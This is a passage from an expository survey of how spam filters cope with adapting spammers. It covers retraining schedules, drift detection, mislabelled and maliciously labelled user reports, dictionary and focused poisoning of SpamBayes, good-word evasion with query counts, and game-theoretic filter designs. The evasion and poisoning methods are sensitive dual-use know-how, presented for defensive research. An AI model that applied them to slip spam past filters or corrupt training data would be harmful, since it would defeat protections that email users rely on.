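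This is good evidence that spammers respond to filters in general, but a comparison of two dates a year apart can't show which filter they were responding to or how quickly. Many spammers who used the trick may also have copied it or bought software that included it, without studying a filter themselves.

### Longer records

Wang and his co-authors later studied more years of spam, using 5.1 million messages from Guenter's archive that covered 1998 to 2013, but they didn't separate the two causes either. They had a program sort the words into ten topics and found that the most popular topic changed more often after 2004. By 2013 the leading topic was account information, which they link to messages imitating social networks. That sounds like ordinary change, as spammers followed people to new services. They also suggest reasons for changes in format, such as disguised links that got past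 filters, but don't test them against alternatives.

Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a logistic regression filter on each year's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001 and then stayed about level, possibly because it had little spam to learn from. Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 were quite accurate on all years. Since all the legitimate mail came from Enron, these filters may partly have learned to recognise Enron's mail.

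In the later years, the names of character encodings, including one used for Japanese, became some of the strongest signs of spam. Bhuthegowda suggests that spammers had adopted encodings to evade filters, but also that the old Enron mail might have lacked them. Wang and his co-authors provide a third possibility. The traps may have been receiving more spam in Japanese, since several of the most common sender domains in the same archive were Japanese by 2012 and 2013.

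An archive can't settle such questions, because developers chose which tricks to detect and when. SpamAssassin's developers wanted to know how long a rule would keep working once spammers could read it. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), written by one of them, follows a rule that recognised a particular format in the markers between parts of a message. The rule matched 17% of the spam the project had received between January 2004 and May 2005, and no legitimate mail. But the developer picked it to show that some very successful rules last, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical rule works.

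A fairer experiment would be to write rules for twenty tricks, publish the rules for ten chosen at random, and use the other ten rules only to count messages. If the tricks whose rules were published then declined faster than the rest, by more than chance would explain, the difference would be the spammers' reaction. Some extra spam would reach people's inboxes during the count.

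## Retraining, and what can go wrong with it

The usual response to a change in spam, whatever its cause, is to retrain the filter on newer mail. The provider has to decide which messages to label, how often to retrain, how much more weight to give recent messages than old ones, and whether to discard old mail.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack list several ways open-source filters choose their training messages. Some filters learn from every message, some learn only from their mistakes, and some go over their mistakes repeatedly until none remain. In *active learning*, the program selects a few messages for a person to label, often those with scores near the threshold. This saves work, but it misses disguised spam that scores far from the threshold, such as a message the filter rates as 5% likely to be spam. Labelling a random sample as well would catch some of these messages, though most of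 the effort would go into mail that is easy to classify.

### How quickly to forget

A filter can favour recent mail by multiplying all past counts by a constant γ each month. The table shows what this does to two words in a mailbox with equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. The first word appears in 1,000 legitimate messages every month. Spammers then start using it in 1,000 messages a month too, so its correct spam probability rises to 50%. The second word appeared in 1,000 spam messages in one month and never in legitimate mail, and it returns a year later. The last column uses Robinson's formula, which pulls the spam probabilities of rare words toward 0.5.

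| γ | First word, after one month | First word, after three months | Second word, when it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (five years of mail, all counted equally) | 2% | 5% | Over 99% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 33% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 60% |

With γ = 0.5, the filter nearly catches up with the first word in three months but loses most of its evidence about the second. With γ = 1, it keeps its evidence about the second word, but its estimate for the first hardly changes. The best setting depends on how often old tricks return. Fawcett expected Christmas words to come back every year, and image spam returned several times after its decline. Bogofilter goes further and deletes any word that hasn't appeared for some time, however informative the word once was.

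### Retraining against added words

Retraining can undo a good-word attack. Once the training mail contains enough spam with one of the added words, the filter stops treating that word as evidence of legitimate mail.

Lowd and Meek tested this on their two Hotmail filters. They used half of the 10,000 test messages for retraining and the other half for the final test. They added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message in the retraining half until the filter let it through. If 100 words were not enough, they used the original message. The 5,000 retraining messages would have made up only 1% of the new training data, so Lowd and Meek gave them more weight by including each one multiple times, trying from one to 100 copies.

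| Filter | Blocked spam under the strongest attack, before retraining | Same attack, after retraining | No attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 87.2% less | 1.4% more | 1.4% more |
| Logistic regression | 99.9% less | 0.15% less | 0.9% more |

All changes are relative to what the original filter blocked without an attack. Both filters recovered almost completely, and logistic regression, which had lost more, did about as well as it had before the attack. The figures may slightly overstate the recovery, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates that worked best on the test data.

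A more serious limitation is that the spammer never responded to the retraining. The good words came from tests of the old filter, and nobody searched for words that would get past the new one. The retrained filter still adds up weights, so it has good words too, and a spammer could look for them in the same way. The experiment shows that a filter can recover from an attack it has examples of, but it didn't test how the filter would handle the next attack. Lowd and Meek called the study preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

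How often spam gets through depends on how quickly the provider and the spammer respond to each other. If the provider takes r days to neutralise a new word list and the spammer then takes s days to replace it, the spam gets through for r / (r + s) of the time. With r = 1 and s = 9, that is 10% of the time. If both take a week, it is half the time.

### Updating only one class

Lowd and Meek retrained on recent mail of both classes, but a provider may have recent examples of only one. Martins da Cruz and Cormack had found that replacing old mail with new in only one class can teach a filter to separate new mail from old, largely because of dates and server names. In a further experiment on the French mailbox, they kept the old mail and added newer messages over ten months. They compared adding both classes, only spam, only legitimate mail, and no new mail.

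Adding both new spam and new legitimate mail to the training data gave the lowest overall error, and adding neither gave the highest. Adding only new spam made the filter miss less spam but flag more legitimate mail. Adding only new legitimate mail had the opposite effect.

One-sided updating could do this harm while lowering the overall error, 1 − AUC, because that measure ignores the threshold. New spam can help a filter rank messages correctly but also raise the scores of legitimate mail. A provider with fresh spam but little fresh legitimate mail might therefore recover part of the loss by resetting the threshold, though the researchers did not test this. The differences in overall error were also small, since this mailbox's error barely rose even without updating.

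### Keeping old mail or discarding it

Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006), in *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, compared three ways of updating a filter. They used two collections of 10,000 emails, each covering a year. They trained the filter on the first 1,000 emails and gave it the rest in date order.

Their own filter stored labelled emails and classified each new message by its three most similar stored emails. Every day they added the emails it had misclassified, and every month they reselected the features it compared. Without the monthly step, new examples would not help the filter learn a spelling that was missing from its feature list. Delany (2005), in *A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering*, had already found that both kinds of update helped.

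The second method was an ensemble of up to ten filters, each built from a different block of mail. Whenever the program added a filter, it dropped those that had done worse than average on the latest block. The third method trained a filter each month on a *sliding window* of 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages and discarded everything older.

| Method | Mailbox 1: legitimate mail flagged | Mailbox 1: spam missed | Mailbox 2: legitimate mail flagged | Mailbox 2: spam missed |
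|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored emails, with errors added | 8.0% | 3.3% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Ensemble | 12.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Sliding window | 24.7% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 9.2% |

The sliding window did worst, mainly because it flagged so much legitimate mail. This is weak evidence against discarding old mail in general, because the mix of messages in the window may explain the result. Both mailboxes received far more spam than legitimate mail, so the latest 500 legitimate messages probably went back further in time than the latest 500 spam messages. The same combination of new spam and older legitimate mail made the filter in the English mailbox flag new mail as spam. A window of 1,000 messages may also be too small.

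The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant, and most people would not accept either at these settings. When Delany and colleagues required all three similar emails to be spam, their filter flagged 2.2% and 2.3% of legitimate mail but missed about 7% and 12% of spam. The ensemble could flag less legitimate mail, 1.2% and 0.6%, but it missed about 19% and 38% of spam.

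### Deciding when to retrain

A provider can retrain its filter on a fixed schedule or wait for evidence that the mail has changed. Programs that look for this evidence are called *drift detectors*. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes detectors that track a classifier's errors from those that compare old and new data directly.

A typical error-based detector keeps a running error rate p and its standard deviation σ, along with the values at the lowest point so far, p_min and σ_min. It reports drift when

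p + σ ≥ p_min + 3σ_min

Suppose a filter has misclassified 1% of 10,000 labelled messages, so σ_min is about 0.1%. A new campaign then raises the filter's error rate to 5%. If p is averaged over all the labelled messages, the detector needs about 500 more labels before it reports drift. If users label one message in twenty, about 10,000 messages will have arrived by then. Detectors that drop older results from the average react sooner, but they still need labels. Delany and colleagues rejected this kind of trigger for spam because it fires only after the filter is already performing badly.

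Detectors that compare the data directly can work before any labels arrive. They can show that scores have shifted, that unfamiliar tokens have become more common, or that many messages share a new format. A simple count would have revealed the sudden rise in Unicode tag characters in February 2026.

Such a detector can't show whether the new messages are spam. The word "invoice" might appear in twice as many messages because of a scam or because a financial year has ended. Renaming a mail server could also set off an alarm without affecting the filter's accuracy. Khan and Sadaoui note that these detectors are more prone to false alarms. They can also miss changes that appear only in the labels, such as a customer losing interest in a newsletter.

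Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detectors on artificial data with known changes and on two real datasets, electricity prices and network traffic, but not on email. Among the detectors that use statistical process control to monitor errors, the one that did best on sudden artificial changes had the lowest average score on the real datasets. Khan and Sadaoui explain that a new pattern has to last for some time before a detector can tell it from noise. Many spam runs last less than ten days, so some may end before a detector can detect them.

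Some systems label their own training data instead of waiting for people to do it. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects when it may be getting worse and retrains itself. On blog spam, it maintained its accuracy without new manual labels and retrained less often than it would have on a fixed schedule. Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, trained personal filters on the decisions of a provider's general filter. On two people's mail, the personal filters did substantially better than the general filter, though training on the users' own feedback worked even better.

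A personal filter trained on a general filter's labels can outperform the general filter because it learns what one person's mail looks like, and occasional labeling mistakes partly cancel out. But if the general filter labels a whole campaign of disguised spam as legitimate, those mistakes may not cancel out, because the personal filter learns to associate the campaign's words with legitimate mail.

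### Recent evidence from phishing links

Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, measured how classifiers of phishing links lose accuracy. They took about 10,000 web addresses from each of four datasets from 2016 to 2024 and trained classifiers on features of the addresses, such as their domains and characters. The table shows the share of phishing links caught by a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The first column of results comes from cross-validation within the training year.

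| Training year | Same year | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | – | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | – | – | 68.9% |

Every classifier did worse on later data, and newer training data helped. But most of the gain on the 2024 links came from moving the training year from 2016 to 2019, and moving it to 2021 added less than one percentage point. The version trained on 2016 links also caught more phishing in 2021 than in 2019, partly because it flagged more links overall, with its false positive rate rising from 21.4% to 33.4%. The datasets came from different repositories, so the differences in the table probably reflect both age and source, as they did in the comparisons between email collections.

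Fernando and Komninos also tried to make retraining less urgent. Their system measures how far a link is from known phishing and harmless links, and reverses the classifier's decision if the link seems closer to the other class. It also counts unusual links and signals that retraining is needed when it finds too many. With 2016 training data, the system raised detection on the 2024 links from 56.9% to 74.1% and cut false positives from 19.3% to 10.3%.

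The system set its limits using a separate calibration set whose links differed from those in the training data, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. The published tables also seem to contain a copying error, because a second type of classifier has identical results on the 2024 links, to the decimal, whether it was trained on 2019 or 2021 data.

Two papers from neighbouring fields suggest that retraining may need to continue indefinitely. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detectors of malware-generated domain names, trained on recent data, started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods. The F1 score of a model that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while that of the best retrained model fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Retraining gave a better score in each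 period but did not stop the decline. These results show that other kinds of detector share the problem, but not how often a spam filter needs retraining.

### Labels from users

Large email services get many of their labels from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) explain in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that most users supply very few labels, so providers combine everyone's reports to train a shared filter.

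These reports are one-sided because people read their inboxes but rarely open the spam folder, so they report missed spam far more often than they rescue legitimate mail. A provider that retrains only on reports could therefore cause the harm that Martins da Cruz and Cormack found when they added only spam. As a remedy, a patent titled *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes asking selected users to label a sample of their incoming mail, including messages the existing filter classifies as spam. The filter doesn't move or delete those messages, so the volunteers see more spam than other users.

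Reports also arrive late, because someone has to read a message before reporting it. During the nine-day "Dan Rather" run, a filter retrained weekly could have gone up to seven days without learning from any reports.

Users also disagree about some messages, which one person considers spam and another wants. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examined such mail. No shared filter can satisfy everyone on it, because the correct label depends on the user. Adding a simple model of each user's preferences increased the amount of spam caught by up to 40%.

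Ordinary labelling mistakes may harm training less than one would expect. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz report that labels from user feedback contain more errors than the decisions of the best filters, including filters trained on those same labels. If mistakes are scattered at random, a word that appears mostly in spam will still appear mostly in messages labelled as spam, so the filter can still learn to associate that word with spam.

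Mistaken labels cause more trouble when a provider uses them to measure accuracy. Suppose a filter is wrong on 1% of messages and users mislabel 5%, independently of the filter. The filter and the users then disagree on 5.9% of messages. If the filter's real error rate doubles to 2%, they disagree on 6.8%. A drift detector based on user reports would have to register that small rise to detect the doubling.

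Noisy feedback can also harm filtering methods that are almost perfect with accurate labels, according to *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008). The training method may explain some of the difference from Cormack and Kołcz's result. Martins da Cruz and Cormack cite work by Sculley showing that noise can easily break some filters that keep training until they make no errors. Such a filter adjusts its weights until it agrees with every label, including the wrong ones.

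Spammers can also supply false labels on purpose. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of user votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using hijacked accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam", so the provider took longer to block the computers sending them. The researchers' method identified 1.1 million accounts that may have been hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

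Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor proposed giving more weight to reports from users whose past reports proved reliable. This makes newly created accounts less useful to a spammer and lets a provider act on a few early reports from trusted users. It probably works less well against hijacked accounts, since a spammer who takes over an account also takes over its owner's reputation.

### Poisoned training mail

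An attacker can damage a filter even if every label is correct. In *poisoning*, the attacker sends messages designed to make the filter worse when it next trains on them. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested such attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organisation retrains its filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive. They also assumed that the attacker could write any message body but could not choose the headers, and that the organisation would always label the attack messages as spam.

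The attack was meant to make the filter flag legitimate mail. If the filter flags enough of it, people have to search their spam folders or switch the filter off, and either way they see more spam. An attacker might also want to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

In the *dictionary attack*, each message contains a huge number of ordinary words. Because the organisation labels it as spam, retraining raises the spam probability of every word in it. SpamBayes calculates this probability, before adjusting for rare words, as

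P(w) = a / (a + b)

where a is the share of spam messages that contain word w, and b is the share of legitimate messages that contain it.

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word found in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones has a spam probability of 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word to the training set as spam raises that probability to 0.83. For a word found in 100 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, the same attack raises it from 0.09 to only 0.16. The attack therefore most affects the spam probabilities of rarer words, such as the specialised terms that help a filter recognise one person's mail.

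In the experiment, 101 attack messages made up about 1% of a training set of 10,000. The version built from 90,000 words common in online discussion groups made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A version built from an English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because the messages were very long. At 204 messages, about 2% of the mail, the attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages together. A limit on message length might have stopped these messages, but Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

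The *focused attack* needs fewer words because it targets one expected message. The researchers chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and tested how much of each one the attacker had to guess. An attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target's words changed the filter's decision for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep a target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, 32% of the targets were misclassified. These percentages are rough because the sample had only 20 targets.

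*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes how poisoning could instead help spam get through. In a hypothetical example, an attacker sends harmless messages that use the words of a planned spam campaign, so that retraining teaches the filter to accept those words. This works only if the filter trains on the harmless messages before the campaign starts. A provider that retrains often to keep up with spammers also gives this attacker more opportunities.

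Poisoning also happens outside experiments. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that the most common kind seen in practice is model skewing, in which attackers use training data to move a classifier's boundary in their favour.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first, *Reject On Negative Impact*, checks each message before adding it to the training data. It trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, compares the two filters on 50 other messages, and repeats this with five random samples. If the filters trained with the new message perform too much worse, the defence excludes that message from the training data.

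This method caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, training on an attack message reduced the small filter's correct decisions about legitimate mail by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced them by more than 4.4. But the method requires several extra rounds of training for every message it checks. It also failed against the focused attack, because that attack targets a future message that isn't in the test sample.

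The second defence recalculates the thresholds after each retraining. The researchers trained SpamBayes on half the mail and used the other half to choose thresholds that separated spam from legitimate mail. Under the dictionary attack, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it marked almost all the spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training mail, so users would have to sort that spam themselves.

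Rejecting harmful training messages could also interfere with ordinary retraining. Spam padded with good words resembles a mild dictionary attack, because it contains many innocent words and users correctly label it as spam. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered by training on such messages. If a defence rejected them, the filter would lose the examples it needs to catch later copies. Nelson and colleagues did not report separate results for padded spam, so it is unclear how often their defence would make this mistake.

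## Designing a filter for an opponent who reacts

Retraining fits a filter to spam that has already arrived. A provider could also try to allow for the spammers' response before putting the filter into use. Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest expected error on mail from a fixed distribution. If senders will adapt to the filter once they meet it, the quantity to minimise is

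expected error of w on (A_w(x), y)

where A_w(x) is what message x becomes after its sender's best reply to a filter with weights w. In the simplest models only spammers reply, so legitimate mail stays as it is. Changing the weights now also changes the mail that the filter will receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys the general theory of predictions that alter the data they are about, and treats games between a classifier and the people it classifies as a special case.

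### The spammer's cheapest change

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues adapted naive Bayes to a spammer who reacts to the filter. In their model, the provider gains or loses a stated amount depending on the filter's decision and the message's true class. The spammer gains a stated amount for each delivered message and loses a stated amount for each change made to it.

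The provider moves first and trains naive Bayes as if nobody will react. The spammer then takes each message that the filter would block and looks for the cheapest way past it. If the message scores g above the threshold, and change j costs cⱼ and lowers the score by sⱼ, the spammer's problem is to

minimise Σ cⱼ subject to Σ sⱼ ≥ g

with both sums running over the chosen changes. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general but quick to solve once the scores are rounded. The spammer makes the changes if they cost less than delivery is worth, and otherwise sends the message as it was.

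In the third move, the provider works out what spam will look like after these changes:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

The adjusted filter uses this in Bayes' theorem in place of P(x′ | spam). The other terms stay the same.

Suppose a filter checks for only two words. "Prize" occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and "meeting" occurs in 2% of spam and 50% of legitimate mail, independently within each class. Delivering a message adds 3 to the spammer's utility. Adding or removing "meeting" subtracts 1, and removing "prize" subtracts 5 because the message then loses much of its appeal. There are 1,000 messages of each class, and both kinds of error count equally.

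| Message contains | Spam before the reply | Spam after the reply | Legitimate mail | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 784 | 0 | 50 | Blocks | Delivers |
| Both words | 16 | 800 | 50 | Delivers | Blocks |
| "meeting" only | 4 | 4 | 450 | Delivers | Delivers |
| Neither word | 196 | 196 | 450 | Delivers | Delivers |

A message with "prize" alone has log-odds of 2.75 of being spam, and adding "meeting" lowers them to −1.14. Adding the word reduces the spammer's payoff by 1, but getting the message delivered raises it by 3, so the spammer adds "meeting" to all 784 blocked messages. The ordinary filter now delivers all the spam. The adjusted filter blocks messages that contain both words, since 800 of those 850 are now spam. It misses 200 spam messages and blocks 50 legitimate ones.

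The filter also delivers messages with "prize" alone, the most obvious spam in the original mail. Under the model, a spammer would always disguise such a message because doing so takes so little effort, so anyone who sends it undisguised must be legitimate.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, using ten-fold cross-validation. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered. In one version, it lost 1 point for each word it added, and in another, 0.1 points for each character in an added word. In a third, it could only replace words with synonyms from a dictionary, and it lost 1 point for each replacement. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam.

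| Spammer's changes | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not published |
| Added words, fixed price | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Against spam with added words, the adjusted filter recovered everything that naive Bayes had lost. It blocked at most one of the 2,412 legitimate messages, while naive Bayes blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers rarely send unaltered spam in this game, so the filter can safely deliver legitimate mail that resembles it. The missing entry in the table matters because the filter would also deliver unaltered spam. In the two-word example, it would miss 984 of 1,000 spam messages if the spammer changed nothing.

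They also let the game continue for more rounds, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. The game never settled, because the words the spammer added became common in spam and stopped lowering the score. The spammer then dropped those words, which let them lower the score again, and went back to using them. The adjusted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels.

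### How much each side has to know

The calculation assumes that the spammer knows the filter's weights and that the provider knows the spammer's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess.

A rough guess of how much the spammer values delivery may not be enough. If that value is 0.5 in the example instead of 3, adding "meeting" is no longer worthwhile, so the spammer leaves the spam unchanged. The adjusted filter, which was built for altered spam, then lets nearly all of it through.

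Lowd and Meek objected to the other half of the assumption, the spammer's perfect knowledge of the filter, and asked how much a spammer could find out by sending test messages. In their theory, the spammer has an ideal message xᵃ, the one that would sell best, and any departure from it has a cost:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The spammer wants to get a message past the filter while changing it as little as possible. As in the good-word experiments, the spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, then sends others to see which ones the filter delivers.

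They proved two results for filters that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. If features can take any numerical value, the best attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The spammer can find that feature by varying each one in turn, and can get as close to the lowest possible cost as desired. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

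The second result is the relevant one for most spam filters, because words are either present or absent. If every change counts equally, the spammer can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The program starts from the delivered message and undoes any difference from the ideal message that isn't needed to pass the filter. It then tries to replace two changes with one, and repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of changes.

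Suppose the program stopped at ten changes when four different ones would have been enough. Every one of the ten is necessary, so any nine of them together fall short of the required reduction g. Those nine include four separate pairs, so the weakest pair contributes less than g/4. The best of the four changes contributes at least g/4, so the program would have replaced the weakest pair with that change instead of stopping.

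Lowd and Meek also proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is computationally intractable in the worst case. A spammer who can't reconstruct a filter can therefore still beat it with little effort.

They tried the method on their two Hotmail filters. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack needed 34 changes and about 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 test messages against logistic regression. A dictionary of 23,000 words reduced the changes to 23 and 10 but raised the number of test messages to 261,000 and 119,000. More than half the attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for logistic regression. Those runs failed because the program could swap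 only words in the body, and none of those swaps changed the filter's decision.

The assumption that spammers know the filter is therefore more realistic than it sounds, at least for a linear filter that stays fixed while they test it. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns would still be useful after the filter is retrained. The assumption that the provider knows what a spammer loses by changing a message is harder to defend, because the provider can't send the spammer test messages to find out. It can only watch which changes spammers make.

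### Choosing a filter that survives the reply

The adjusted filter in the example counters the spammer's last change, but the spammer can get around it just by no longer adding "meeting". A provider that thinks one step further ahead would compare filters by the errors each makes *after* the spammer has adapted to it. The table gives total errors on the 2,000 messages.

| Filter blocks | No reply | Best reply | Best reply if disguising "prize" costs 1 |
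|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" without "meeting" (ordinary) | 266 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| "prize" with "meeting" (adjusted) | 1,034 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| "prize" in any message | 300 | 300 | 1,100 |

The third filter ignores "meeting". To get past it, a spammer would have to remove "prize" and would lose more by doing so than delivery is worth, so the spammer leaves the mail unchanged. When no spammer reacts, this filter makes 34 more errors than the ordinary one.

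Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied it to spam filters. The provider chooses

w* = argmin_w max L(w, D′), with D′ ranging over the senders' best replies to w

L is the provider's loss, including a penalty on large weights, and D′ is the training mail after the senders have altered it. Their best replies are the versions that minimise

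(1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(score of xᵢ′) + (ρ/2) ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²]

The first term is the harm to a sender from a high score, and the second is the penalty for moving a message away from its original form. If several replies suit the senders equally well, the provider uses the "max" to plan for the worst one.

In the simplest version, ℓ is the score itself, and the spammer's best reply is to subtract w/ρ from every message's features. This lowers every score by ‖w‖²/ρ. Doubling all the weights doubles the scores but quadruples this drop, so the model discourages the large weights that helped good-word attacks against logistic regression.

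The senders in this model act in their own interest rather than to hurt the provider. This is a more plausible description of spammers than the one in worst-case models, where the sender's only aim is to do harm. The model also covers legitimate senders, who want to avoid being blocked too. In one version with a low penalty for changes, the simulated senders added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18, but added and deleted fewer than two in each legitimate one.

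Brückner and Scheffer tested the method on four email collections, the longest covering about seven years. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, and repeated this 20 times. They tested the filters on the later mail, divided into 20 successive blocks per collection. The best leader-follower filter had a significantly higher F1 score than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of the 80 blocks and a significantly lower one in 5.

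Most methods performed similarly on the one collection that spanned only about three months, which Brückner and Scheffer attribute to the lack of change over so short a period. The leader-follower filters were still slightly ahead there, so they showed no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, they needed more computing time, and the extra time grew with the number of training messages while their advantage in accuracy shrank.

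The results are weaker evidence for the game itself. Spammers hadn't written the messages in those collections in response to the filters being tested, so the experiment measured how well the filters handled later mail in general. An earlier model, in which both sides move without seeing each other's choice, did about as well, losing to the leader-follower filter in 16 blocks and beating it in 14. There were only 400 training messages, so part of the gain may come from using scarce data more cautiously.

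Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, trained filters on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails dated between 1993 and 2007 and tested them year by year. Their simulated spammer generates new spam instead of altering old messages, so each word in a message is either present or absent. The filter trained against this spammer was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression on mail up to 2001 but noticeably better on later mail. In every year from 2003, it also beat Brückner and Scheffer's filter with at least one setting.

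That last comparison is generous, because a provider has to choose the setting before seeing the later mail. The filter did best when the simulated spam amounted to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training data, and 25% was the worst setting in every year but one. Benfield and colleagues suggest that too much simulated spam gives the simulated spammer unrealistic influence. The results also depended heavily on where the simulated spammer started, and were most reliable when it began by imitating real messages.

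These games are also hard to solve. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, even with a simple squared error. In *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025) offer a faster method for the version in which the provider assumes that a spammer with several equally good responses will choose the one worst for the filter. They test it on spam classification, among other problems. Faster methods make larger filters practical, but the provider still has to set the penalty that the model gives the spammer for changing messages.

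### Training for missing words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, avoided prices altogether. They assumed that an opponent can delete up to K features from any message, and trained a filter for the worst possible choice. With yᵢ = 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the filter minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over deletions of [1 − yᵢ w · xᵢ′]₊

where xᵢ′ is message i after the deletions, [z]₊ is z or zero, whichever is larger, and C balances the two terms. The worst deletions are easy to find, because they are the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. That keeps the whole problem solvable by standard methods, although it has far more variables than an ordinary support vector machine.

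Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above zero, and a spam message contains three spam words that add 7 to its score and ordinary words that subtract 3. If the spam words have weights of 5, 1 and 1, disguising the first lowers the score to −1, and the message gets through. If each has a weight of 7/3, disguising any one of them leaves a score of about 1.67, and the filter still blocks the message. Training with K = 1 favours equal weights.

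They tested the filter on a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features and on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox with 185 features. In each case they trained on 50 messages, tested on 300, and deleted up to 50 features from the test messages. On the public collection, the filter made fewer errors than a support vector machine even when they deleted nothing. On the personal mail, it made fewer errors with up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters did no better than labeling every message legitimate.

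Preparing for deletions therefore did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but the training sets were tiny and the result may not hold for larger ones. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the support vector machine had overfitted, or that the mail had changed over time. With half a million training messages, there would be much less overfitting to correct.

The test was also favourable because they chose K using separate messages with the same number of deletions as the test messages, whereas a provider doesn't know how many words spammers will disguise next month. The model also covers only the removal of features. Spreading the weights may help somewhat against added words, since no single innocent word then has much weight, but the formula doesn't require the filter to withstand them.

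### Changes outside the model

Each method builds a filter from a different guess about the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues need a list of possible changes, with a figure for how much each would burden the spammer. Brückner and Scheffer need one overall figure for that burden and a way to measure how much a message has changed. Globerson and Roweis need the number of deletions. A provider can estimate these figures from past attacks, but the estimates then describe tricks spammers have already used.

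The last column of the error table shows what happens when a guess goes out of date. The third filter relied on the high cost of removing "prize". If spammers discover an invisible character that hides the word from the filter but not from the reader, that cost falls from 5 to 1. The filter then misses all the spam and still blocks the 100 legitimate messages that mention a prize, so it does worse than the ordinary filter. Disguising spam has become cheaper in practice too. Rewording a whole message once took a person's time, but the language model that Josten and Weis used did it for a fraction of a cent.

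The model can't account for some changes because it has no feature for them. A spammer who moves the offer into an image removes all the words at once, rather than deleting K words or shifting the message a short distance. The image itself lies outside the set of features used in the game.

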